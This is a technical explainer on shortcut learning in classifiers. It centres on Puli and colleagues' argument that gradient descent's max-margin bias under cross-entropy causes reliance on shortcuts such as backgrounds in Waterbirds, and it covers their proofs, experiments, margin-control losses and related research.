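# Rajesh Ranganath and colleagues on shortcut learning caused by gradients and cross-entropy

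## What is shortcut learning, and what does the paper say that earlier explanations did not?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning classifier learns to predict from a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data, then fails on data where the cue no longer accompanies that answer. In the standard example, a network learns to label cows by detecting grass, which appears in most photographs of them, and then misses a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered many such cases under one name. In one case, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and it did badly on scans from hospitals not represented in its training data.

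Here, a *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes in other settings. A *stable feature*, such as the shape of the cow, keeps the same relation to the label across settings.

In *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Aahlad Puli, Lily Zhang, Yoav Wald and Rajesh Ranganath ask why classifiers use shortcuts even when the input contains a wholly reliable stable feature. They attribute this to the standard way of training. All four were at New York University when they presented the work at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

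### Two datasets

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can classify most training images by the background, which is a shortcut, instead of the bird, which is the stable feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

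The same researchers turned CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into a similar test. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, which is less than 1%.

In both datasets, two labels and two shortcut values give four groups of images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. An average can almost completely hide poor accuracy on a rare group. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, then a standard image network, until it classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group. On new Waterbirds images, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, it scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group, which is worse than guessing at random between two labels. These results are from 2019, but *When Are Learning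 Biases Equivalent?* (2025) still lists both datasets as standard benchmarks.

Puli and colleagues divide the examples more coarsely. They imagine a classifier that uses only the shortcut. The examples it gets right, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, form the *shortcut group*, and the rest form the *leftover group*.

### The explanation from dataset shift

The usual account attributes shortcut learning to *dataset shift*, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on. For example, suppose a stable feature matches the label 80% of the time, a shortcut matches it 90% of the time in training, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds are 0.18 to 0.08 that the shortcut is right. The best possible classifier for these data therefore follows the shortcut whenever they disagree, and it is 90% accurate. If the shortcut matches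 the label only 10% of the time in later data, that classifier's accuracy drops to 10%, while a classifier that used only the stable feature would still be 80% accurate.

In this case, training found the best predictor for the available data (statisticians call this the *Bayes-optimal* predictor), and the problem arose because the data changed afterwards. Even the optimal model needs the shortcut if the other features are noisy or not expressive enough. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) lists this among the known reasons why removing a shortcut can lower a model's accuracy.

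### The puzzle of the perfect stable feature

This account doesn't explain shortcut learning when the stable feature in the example is right 100% of the time instead of 80%. The shortcut is then wrong whenever the two disagree, so the best classifier ignores the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues call a stable feature *perfect* if it determines the label, and a task whose input contains such a feature a *perception task*. They point out that many benchmark tasks are of this kind. Waterbirds fits by construction, because its makers labelled each bird by species before choosing a background. CelebA fits a little more loosely, because where blond ends is partly a matter of judgement, but the hair is visible in the photograph and gender should add no further information about its colour.

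In symbols, let x be the input, y the label, z the shortcut and s(x) the stable feature. The feature is perfect if y = d(s(x)) for some fixed function d. It follows that

y ⟂ (x, z) | s(x)

which reads: once the stable feature is known, neither the shortcut nor anything else in the input carries further information about the label. Write p_tr for probabilities in the training data and p_te for probabilities in the test data. Then, as Puli and colleagues set it out,

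p_tr(y | x) = p_tr(y | s(x)) = p_te(y | s(x)) = p_te(y | x).

The two outer equalities hold because the rest of the input adds nothing to s(x). The middle one holds because the stable feature's relation to the label is the same in training and test data. So the best predictor for the training data is also best for the test data, however the shortcut relates to the label there. A learner that found this predictor would be unaffected by this kind of shift, but the networks that scored 60.0% and 41.1% were trained on exactly these tasks and did not find it.

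Some shortcuts arise because the training data don't determine which feature matters. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, every star in the training images is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in one of the other two corners. Position therefore fits the labels as well as shape does, and no learner could infer the intended rule from the images alone. In Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label, but the background doesn't in one image in twenty, so the training set contains evidence against the shortcut. The trained network classifies those exceptions correctly, yet it has not learned to ignore the background.

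Earlier work had already suggested that the learner contributes to shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts both to opportunities in the data and to the way a network combines features into a decision rule. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a task in which a network must sort digits into even and odd. Each training image has a white patch, in the bottom left corner if the digit is even and in the bottom right if it is odd. An ordinary fully connected network learns to rely on the patch's position and fails when the test images place it at random. A network that processes small pieces of the image separately, ignoring where they came from, is unaffected, even though the data and the shift are the same. The difference in that example comes from the architecture, whereas Puli and colleagues suspect the loss and the optimiser.

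### Log-loss, margins and where gradient descent ends up

Take a classifier that outputs a number f(x), positive when it predicts the class labelled +1 and negative when it predicts the class labelled −1. The *margin* on an example is the label times the output, y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the classifier is more confident. *Log-loss*, also called cross-entropy, is a penalty computed from the margin:

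loss = log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))).

Three correct predictions, with margins of 1, 5 and 20, come out as follows.

| Margin | Probability given to the right label | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000002 |

The three have the same number of errors, but the first has about 47 times the log-loss of the second, and the second has about three million times the log-loss of the third. Increasing the margin always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero.

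Standard training uses gradient-based optimisation to minimise the average log-loss over the training examples, adjusting the model's weights in small steps that each lower the loss. Puli and colleagues call this *default-ERM* (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is the general practice of minimising average loss on a training sample).

Suppose the classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x, and the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some weight vector w classifies every example correctly. A perfect stable feature that is linear in the input guarantees this. Doubling such a w doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The direction of w can still converge, and it alone determines how the model classifies. Usually many directions separate the data. A training method's tendency to pick one kind of solution among many that fit is its *inductive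 bias*.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent picks. It converges to the direction of the *max-margin solution*:

the w with the smallest norm ‖w‖ such that yₙ w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every training example n.

Training reaches the max-margin solution from any starting point and with any small enough step size, because of the shape of the loss. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin, and soon only the examples with the smallest margins affect the updates. The weights end up as a combination of those few examples, which is the condition that defines the max-margin solution.

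Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance from that direction has fallen only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

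The theorem that Puli and colleagues build on has two limits. It covers linear models, and extends to a single layer of a network only under restrictive conditions, so it is only a guide for the deep networks used on Waterbirds. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while many practitioners, including Puli and colleagues in their experiments, use an optimiser called Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Soudry and colleagues had already warned that Adam changes the bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam also maximises a margin, but one that measures the size of w by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) links the outcome to the stability constant, a small positive number in Adam's update rule. With a fixed constant, Adam ends at the same max-margin direction as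 gradient descent, and without one it ends at the direction that maximises the largest-entry margin. Adam therefore still favours large margins, though it may change which large-margin classifier training finds.

### What the title denies

Soudry and colleagues saw the max-margin bias as mostly beneficial, since it helped explain why large networks do well on new data and why it is useful to keep training after the errors are gone. Puli and colleagues show that the same bias can lead to shortcut learning. The max-margin solution is the classifier with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the margins need not be equal. They prove that in a simple linear perception task, this classifier can depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect stable feature. As a remedy, they propose losses that discourage very large margins.

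The title makes a stronger claim than the argument does. Puli and colleagues accept that data shift happens and that it does the damage people notice, but they deny that it explains why the classifier came to use the background. They argue that training creates this dependence and shift exposes it. The Waterbirds figures fit this well, because the 60.0% was measured on new images of a kind already in the training set. Such images are rare enough that the average is still 97.3%, but a shift that made them common would turn a small overall error into a large one. The argument also doesn't apply to cases like the 80% and 90% example, where the stable feature is noisy and the shortcut really does help.

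Less of this was new than the title suggests, but the new part is important. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* had already studied a noiseless problem and blamed inductive bias, but for regression and for *overparameterized* models, which have more parameters than training examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) gave an explanation based on memorisation: a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses a noisy stable feature has to memorise a constant fraction of the whole training set. Puli and colleagues object that in that setting the shortcut is informative even when the stable feature is known, so the best predictor also uses it and there is no puzzle to explain. The closest forerunner is a 2021 paper by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur,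 who allowed perfect stable features and showed that max-margin classifiers can put some weight on the shortcut. However, their models were overparameterized, and putting some weight on a shortcut does not necessarily do harm. Puli and colleagues add a case with fewer parameters than examples in which the model does no better than chance on the leftover group.

Later papers have taken up the problem in these terms. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) borrows the name "perception tasks" and treats them as one of the most canonical cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that the puzzle extends beyond linear models to a two-layer network trained on log-loss. In its setup, a combination of two inputs fully determines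 the label, and a simpler third input is the shortcut. When the shortcut is strong enough, accuracy in the leftover group tends to zero as the number of inputs grows.

In the preprint and the conference PDF, the paper's abstract says that the bias toward max-margin "is unsuitable" for perception tasks. On the NeurIPS proceedings page, the abstract says "may be unsuitable" instead. The softer wording fits the evidence better, since the proof covers one family of linear tasks and the case for deep networks rests on experiments.

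## Why would training choose the shortcut when the stable feature is enough?

Puli and colleagues approach this question through a task simple enough to analyse on paper. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an input made of d numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ].

The second number is the label itself, so it is a perfect stable feature that a linear model can use with only one weight. The first number is the shortcut. z equals y with probability 0.9 in the training data and 0.1 in the test data. The constant B, which is greater than 1, sets the shortcut's size. The other d − 2 numbers, written δ, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and are unrelated to the label.

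A linear model has a weight w_z for the shortcut, a weight w_y for the stable feature and a list of weights w_e for the noise. Setting w_y to 1 and all the others to 0 classifies every example correctly, in training and at test, with a margin of exactly 1. Training ought to find this stable-only classifier, [0, 1, 0].

### What training finds

The main experiment used a linear model with d = 300 and B = 10, trained on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 epochs the model classified every training example correctly, and its log-loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck. Its test accuracy was under 40%, worse than guessing. It correctly classified about 90% of new examples in the shortcut group but only about 30% in the leftover group, which makes up nine tenths of the test data.

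Yet the model had fitted all of the roughly 100 leftover examples in its training set by using the noise weights, which had adapted to the random numbers attached to those examples. This fails on new leftover examples because their random numbers are different.

Puli and colleagues report three variations on this run.

| Model | Training examples | d | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 300 | under 40% |
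| Linear | 1,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Linear, with weight decay | 1,000 | 800 | about 50% |
| Two-layer network | 3,000 | 100 | under 40% |

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is the usual remedy for overfitting. Here a tiny penalty of 10⁻⁸ brought the model up to chance level. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones made the model worse than it was with no penalty. Ranganath and colleagues' explanation is that weight decay favours the shortcut because B makes it change the output ten times as much as the stable feature does for the same amount of weight.

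The two-layer network still failed after 40,000 epochs, with a training loss below 10⁻¹⁰. Unlike the linear models, it is heavily overparameterized: its 200 hidden units give it about 20,000 weights for 3,000 examples.

The run with d = 200 is awkward to interpret because its model still gave the shortcut some positive weight but got everything right. Removing 100 columns of pure noise was enough to eliminate the errors.

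### The theorem

The shortcut contributes B·w_z to the output, up to sign, and the stable feature contributes w_y. In the shortcut group the two push the same way. In the leftover group they oppose each other, and the margin on a new example is

w_y − B·w_z + noise,

where the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. If B·w_z is larger than w_y, accuracy on new leftover examples can't exceed 50%. This inequality is therefore what Puli and colleagues set out to prove.

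Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of them in the leftover group. Theorem 1 states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, whenever

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

the max-margin solution has B·w_z > w_y, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) over the draw of the training data. So the exceptions to the shortcut must be few, there must be many noise features for each exception, and the shortcut must be large.

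Corollary 1 removes the suspicion that this is only a disease of oversized models. Set d = τn, with τ between 0 and 1, so that there are fewer weights than examples. The conclusion still holds if

k < n · min{1/10, τ/(C₁·log(3n))}.

The price is that the leftover group must be a shrinking fraction of the data as n grows, although the fraction shrinks only logarithmically.

### The proof

Gradient descent on log-loss converges toward the max-margin solution, the classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The proof divides the candidates into a shortcut group, where B·w_z > w_y, and a stable group, where w_y ≥ B·w_z. It then finds an upper bound on the smallest norm in the shortcut group and a lower bound on the smallest in the stable group. If the upper bound is below the lower one, the max-margin solution must rely mainly on the shortcut.

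For the upper limit, we only need to build one classifier with a small norm. We start with the shortcut alone and set w_z = 1/B. Every example in the shortcut group then has a margin of 1, and the squared norm is 1/B². With B = 10 that is 0.01, compared with 1 for the stable-only classifier. But the k leftover examples have a margin of −1.

The noise weights repair this. Multiply each leftover example's noise vector by its label, add up the results, and scale the sum by a small number γ:

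w_e = γ · Σ yᵢδᵢ, summed over the leftover group.

For a leftover example, this sum includes its own noise vector, and the product of a noise vector with itself is about d. Its margin therefore rises by about γd. For an example in the shortcut group, the sum includes only unrelated vectors, whose products largely cancel, so its margin moves up or down by only about γ√(kd). Raising the leftover margins from −1 to +1 takes γ ≈ 2/d, and the whole classifier then costs

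‖w‖² ≈ 4k/d + 1/B².

Memorising is cheap when there are many noise features for each exception.

The lower limit comes from convex duality, which turns any valid weighting of the margin requirements into a floor under the norm. The weighting chosen here amounts to taking an average. Take a set of 2Mk training examples that includes all the leftover ones, where M is a whole number no greater than n/(2k), and average their margins. In the stable camp the shortcut contributes no more than the stable feature does, so together they supply at most 2w_y. The noise supplies little, because the average of many unrelated noise vectors is short. Every margin must be at least 1, so the average must be too, and this forces

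‖w‖² ≥ 1 / (4 + (√d + ε)²/(2Mk)),

where ε is an allowance for bad luck in the random draw. With M as large as possible, the floor is roughly 1/(4 + d/n), or at least 0.2 when there are fewer weights than examples. Noise can rescue a handful of exceptions at almost no cost, but it can't raise the margins of the whole training set at once.

Suppose that n = 100,000, d = 30,000, k = 10 and B = 100, with ε = 5.5 and M = 5,000. With the same allowance for bad luck, the proof's upper limit is

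γ²k(√d + ε)² + (1 + γε√(dk))²/B², where γ = 2/(d − 4ε√(kd)).

This comes to about 0.004, while the lower limit for the stable camp is about 0.23, more than fifty times as much. The max-margin solution would therefore rely mainly on the shortcut, although a single weight on the stable feature would classify everything correctly.

These figures illustrate the two limits, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. At ε = 5.5, the paper's formula for the probability that the limits hold gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The result is negative mostly because the formula is loose. A standard normal variable falls more than 5.5 from zero about four times in a hundred million draws, so the allowance would very probably be enough for 100,000 examples.

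### Does the proof explain the experiment?

The same formulas give a different result for the main experiment. There k is about 100, which is at the theorem's limit of n/10. The proof's shortcut classifier would have a squared norm of about 4 × 100/300 + 1/100 ≈ 1.34, which is larger than the stable-only classifier's squared norm of 1. The shortcut classifier probably wouldn't fit the training data either, since memorising 100 examples with 300 features would disturb the other margins by about 1.15 on average, which is more than the margin of 1 they need.

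The formal conditions are even further from being met. The constants in the appendix make C₁ about 5.6 million, so with n = 1,000 and k = 100 the theorem requires d to be more than four billion. Corollary 1 requires about 110 million training examples before it allows even one leftover example. The 1.34 doesn't depend on these constants. The illustration above suggests they are far larger than necessary, as constants in proofs of this kind often are.

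This calculation doesn't rule out a max-margin solution for those 1,000 points that relies on the shortcut, because some other mixture of shortcut, stable feature and noise might have a norm below 1. Computing the max-margin solution directly would settle the question, and is easy for a problem this small, but Puli and colleagues don't report doing so. The theorem proves that the max-margin bias produces shortcut learning in some tasks, but it leaves open whether that happened in the plotted run.

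One alternative explanation is that the run stopped too early. With all weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves w_z about eight times as far as w_y, because the shortcut is ten times as large and right 90% of the time. The model then multiplies w_z by another ten to compute its output, so the shortcut's influence initially grows about 80 times as fast. Puli and colleagues included B to mimic the finding that networks tend to learn shortcuts first. Gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction so slowly that an early lead of that size could well last 50,000 epochs.

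The choice of optimiser may also matter. The paper doesn't name the one used for the plotted run, though the weight-decay run used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam can favour solutions whose largest weight is small over those whose weights have a small Euclidean length, and memorising through noise uses small weights on about 300 features. In the same rough calculation, the largest of these weights would be about 0.2, compared with 1 for the stable-only classifier. Adam might therefore lead to memorisation in cases where plain gradient descent wouldn't. This is a conjecture, but it matters because the paper's title blames gradients in general.

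The run with d = 200 fits the argument better than the main run does. With fewer noise features, memorising is harder (4k/d rises from 1.33 to 2), and the failure disappears. So the part of the argument about noise seems right even in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

### Explanations from the final solution

Some theories attribute shortcut learning to the solution that training would reach if it ran forever. Others attribute it to the course of training, in which the model picks up the shortcut early and something then stops it from learning the stable feature.

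Theorem 1 and the memorisation account in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* are both about the final solution. That paper's experiments gave extra weight to the rare groups during training and varied model size. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example had more than 60%. But without the extra weight, models of every size did badly, which agrees with Corollary 1 that overparameterization isn't necessary for shortcut learning.

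The original memorisation account fails when the stable feature is perfect. A model that uses this feature has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the shortcut must memorise k examples, so a bias toward memorising fewer examples would favour the stable feature. The proof by Puli and colleagues replaces the number of memorised examples with the norm of the weights. Memorising ten examples can require a smaller norm than putting a weight of 1 on the stable feature.

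Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur proved in 2021 that a max-margin classifier can have w_z > 0. Puli and colleagues use the run with d = 200 to show why this isn't enough, since the model in that run has w_z > 0 and makes no errors. Errors depend on whether B·w_z exceeds w_y.

The factor B has a counterpart in real images. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its *availability*, meaning how easily a model can extract it. One measure they use for availability is amplification, a scaling factor that plays the same role as B. In pictures containing a circle and a square, each coloured according to one feature, a ResNet-18 network relied more on the larger shape's feature, even when the smaller shape's feature predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background's share of the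 image or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

Their findings on linear models seem to contradict the theorem. Amplifying the shortcut hardly affected linear models, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation produced a clear bias, and deeper networks were more biased. They also prove a version of this contrast for very wide two-layer networks, using an approximation that describes the learned function but not the steps that lead to it.

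The likely explanation is that no linear model can fit every example in their data, because both features are imperfect and there are no separate noise features with which to memorise the exceptions. The weights therefore converge to finite values, and making a feature ten times larger makes its weight ten times smaller. In the task with B·z, y and δ, the data are separable. Scaling up any classifier that fits them reduces the loss further, and training favours the one that needs the least weight. Scale matters to a linear model only when the data are separable, but it seems to matter to nonlinear networks in both cases.

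### Explanations from the path, and from the optimiser

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In one test, the top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the bottom half is a photograph of a car or a truck, which always agrees with it. Worst-group accuracy was only 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When the researchers retrained just the last layer on balanced data, accuracy rose to 71.0% and 84.7%, so both networks had learned a good deal about cars and trucks but had hardly used it.

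Another of their results fits poorly with a simple reading of the max-margin explanation. They marked images of handwritten digits with a small patch whose colour indicated the class, then swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with Adam scored 86%, against 66.6% for SGD, and also had larger margins on its training data, so larger margins went with less reliance on the shortcut. This shows that margin size alone is a poor guide to shortcut reliance, but it doesn't refute Puli and colleagues, who object more to *unequal* margins than to large ones.

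Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the preference for simple features to the update rule. In their theoretical task, gradient descent turns every hidden unit toward the same simple feature and ends with a straight decision boundary, while a simplified Adam also uses a second feature. Their claim is about the final weights, which depend on the optimiser. The theorems assume a linear loss, which lacks the long tail that causes training with log-loss to keep increasing margins, so the preference can evidently arise without cross-entropy.

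The clearest evidence that the training path matters is LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof about a two-layer network. SGD learns the shortcut first, and the shortcut's weight grows exponentially. The stable feature's weight also grows, but from a much smaller starting value. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the strong shortcut suppresses further growth of the stable feature.

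Puli and colleagues had objected that a bias toward simple features describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why a model fails to learn the better feature later. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's account, the early preference causes the later failure, a link that earlier work on early preferences lacked. Margins are again part of the mechanism, but the max-margin solution doesn't cause this failure. LaBonte and Muthukumar identify the max-margin network in their task with one that ignores the shortcut altogether, and training doesn't reach that network.

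Their theorem covers a set length of training and a leftover group whose share of the data shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. When they held that share fixed and large enough in simulations, the network eventually learned the stable feature, in some cases after about 500 steps, and then classified both groups correctly. Some hidden units specialised in the stable feature, while others kept the shortcut throughout training.

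## How do margin-control losses work, and when should they remove the shortcut?

In the synthetic task, any weight on the shortcut makes the two groups' margins differ, by 2B·w_z if we ignore the noise. Log-loss can still go to zero as long as every margin keeps growing, but a loss that is lowest when all margins are equal penalises the difference. The stable feature produces equal margins, since a model that outputs b·y gives every example a margin of exactly b.

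Noise weights could also make the margins equal, by lifting the leftover examples one at a time. Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues rules this out when there are fewer weights than examples:

If d < n and a linear classifier gives all n training examples the same margin b > 0, then with probability 1 its weight vector is w = [0, b, 0, …, 0].

For the proof, write the equal-margin condition for example i as

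w_e·(yᵢδᵢ) = b − w_y − B·w_z·(yᵢzᵢ).

The right-hand side takes only two values, one for each group. Suppose that at least one of them isn't zero. Then d − 2 of these equations, as many as there are noise weights, fix the noise weights completely. The remaining equations contain other random noise vectors, and the chance that the same weights satisfy those too is zero. So both values must be zero, which forces w_z = 0 and w_y = b, and the noise weights vanish as well. There is also a shorter route. The conditions form n linear equations in d unknowns, random noise makes the columns independent, and such a system has at most one solution. [0, b, 0, …, 0] is obviously a solution. (Both arguments need at least one leftover example in the training set.)

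Theorem 1 requires enormous samples, but Theorem 2 has no hidden constants and covers the main experiment, which has 300 weights and 1,000 examples. But Theorem 2 applies only when the margins are exactly equal, so training still needs a loss that leads to equal margins.

### The four losses

Puli and colleagues propose four margin-control losses. Here, m is the margin, ℓ(a) is the log-loss at a margin of a, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1.

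- σ-damp: ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T)))
- σ-stitch: ℓ(m) when m ≤ u, and ℓ(2u − m) when m > u
- marg-log: ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²)
- spectral decoupling (SD): ℓ(m) + λ·m²

σ-damp shrinks the margin before applying log-loss, and shrinks large margins the most. The damped value therefore rises with m at first and later falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives m/T = 1 + exp(−m/T), so the peak is at a margin of about 1.278T, where the damped value is about 0.278T. The paper's main text gives 0.278T as the margin too, which is a slip. The appendix has it right, because there a factor of 1.278 moves the lowest point of the loss to a margin of 1.

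σ-stitch follows log-loss up to u and then turns into its mirror image, which leaves a sharp notch at u. The other two losses add a penalty for large outputs, and each is lowest where the slope of the penalty cancels the slope of log-loss. For SD this means 1/(1 + exp(m)) = 2λm. With λ = 0.1, the value in the paper's image and text experiments, the solution is m ≈ 1.18.

| Loss | Setting | Margin where it is lowest | Slope at a margin of 10 |
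|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | | none | −0.00005 |
| σ-damp | T = 1 | 1.28 | 0.0002 |
| σ-stitch | u = 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| marg-log | λ = 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.02 |
| SD | λ = 0.1 | 1.18 | 2.0 |

The last column shows how strongly each loss acts to reduce a margin that has grown far too large. SD has the strongest effect. σ-damp has barely any, because it levels off at log 2 ≈ 0.69 for very large margins, so an example with a margin that is far too large tends to keep it.

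Each of the four losses is lowest at a single margin value, so the average over the training set is lowest only when every margin has that value. In the synthetic task with d < n, by Theorem 2, only one linear classifier achieves this, and it uses only the stable feature. For SD and σ-stitch, the average loss is also convex in the weights of a linear model, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The other two losses lack that guarantee.

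The experiments support this. In the main linear experiment, log-loss ended below 40% test accuracy, while σ-damp came close to 100% and the other three reached 100% within 5,000 epochs. All four reached 100% with the two-layer network.

These results don't show which explanation of the original failure is right. Under log-loss, the pressure to correct early reliance on the shortcut fades exponentially as the margins grow, while under SD it lasts until the margins are equal. Margin control should therefore help whether log-loss failed because of the max-margin solution or because training stopped long before reaching it.

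### Gradient starvation

SD predates the idea of margin control. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) derived it in *Gradient Starvation* from a theory about how features compete during training. In this theory, once a quickly learned feature has given most examples large margins, too little gradient remains for learning the other features. LaBonte and Muthukumar later gave a similar account.

Their illustration uses two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the classes were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not restore the curved boundary, but SD did.

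The formal result concerns very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their weights. When two features overlap slightly, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The overlap must be small enough that each feature belongs almost entirely to one block of examples.

Puli and colleagues object that their synthetic task breaks this condition. As they read it, the condition implies that any two examples have an inner product close to zero. With B = 10, two examples that share a label and a shortcut value have an inner product of 101 plus a noise term. SD still works perfectly on these data, so they conclude that equal margins can explain its success there but gradient starvation can't.

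The objection is sound against the starvation theorem but weaker against the derivation of SD, which Pezeshki and colleagues say holds for any amount of overlap. In that derivation, each training example has a number α, which at the end of training equals the size of its log-loss gradient. Under ordinary weight decay, the α of one example affects the α of others. When the penalty falls on the outputs instead, the equation becomes

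dα/dt = η·(log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ),

where η is the learning rate. Every example follows this same equation, which has only one resting point, so every example ends with the same α and hence the same margin. The theory behind SD thus leads to equal margins as well, though its authors present the result as decoupling. The derivation does assume that the model can produce any set of outputs on the training data, which 300 weights can't do for 1,000 examples. For the linear experiment, Theorem 2 is the better explanation.

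### Squared loss and noisy features

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the max-margin bias is not the only major cause of shortcut learning, because shortcuts can survive SD. They first prove that, as λ grows, the decision boundary under SD approaches the boundary under squared loss. The reason is that a strong penalty keeps all margins near zero, where log-loss is close to log 2 − m/2. The SD loss is then approximately

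λm² − m/2 + log 2 = λ·(m − 1/(4λ))² + constant,

which is a squared error with the same target margin, 1/(4λ), for every example.

They then show that squared loss can favour shortcuts. Their data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut matches the label. If the cluster centres are orthogonal unit vectors, a linear model trained on squared loss gives each cluster's direction a weight of π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. When v = 0, every cluster gets a weight of 1, whatever its size. When v = 0.05, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.9 and one with 5% gets 0.5.

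In one of their experiments, a two-layer network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour of the digit matched the label 95% of the time in training. Test accuracy was about 92% with log-loss, squared loss and SD, compared with more than 98% for a network trained on ordinary digits. The three losses also gave nearly the same accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. These runs used λ = 0.1, far from the limit in the proof. Lim and colleagues also write the penalty as (λ/2)·m², which is half as strong as the version above.

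In the synthetic task, this doesn't conflict with Theorem 2. In terms of the margin, squared loss is (m − 1)², so it too is lowest when all margins are equal. The classifier [0, 1, 0, …, 0] brings it to zero, and with d < n no other linear classifier does. The SD penalty removes the shortcut there at any strength.

The outcome changes when the stable feature is noisy. Suppose that a model sees the shortcut z, which matches the label 90% of the time (a correlation of 0.8), and a stable coordinate equal to y plus random noise of variance s². With unlimited data, least squares gives these weights:

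- shortcut: 0.8s²/(0.36 + s²)
- stable feature: 0.36/(0.36 + s²)

With no noise, the shortcut has zero weight. Its weight grows with the noise variance s² and exceeds the stable feature's weight once s² is above 0.45. At that point, the sign of the stable coordinate still gives the right label 93% of the time, more often than the shortcut does.

Part of this reliance is justified, because here again the best predictor also uses the shortcut. If the noise is normally distributed, the log-odds of the label are 2/s² times the stable coordinate plus about 2.2 times the shortcut.

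But least squares gives the shortcut about twice as much weight, relative to the stable feature, as the best predictor does (about 2.2s² versus 1.1s²). At s² = 0.6, the best predictor classifies 67% of leftover examples correctly and least squares only 33%. Given enough data, ordinary log-loss would find the best predictor in this example. A very strong SD penalty would roughly double the shortcut's relative weight, so margin control would do harm here.

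This matters even for photographs in which the label is plainly visible. A network's final layer makes the decision using features computed by earlier layers, and those features may measure the shape of a bird or the colour of hair only roughly. The input can therefore contain a perfect stable feature even when the final layer doesn't receive one.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study classifiers fitted to such computed features. Whitening centres and rescales the data so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They show that a max-margin classifier fitted to whitened data minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or above. If all margins can equal 1, the classifier achieves this, so whitening can equalise margins without changing the loss.

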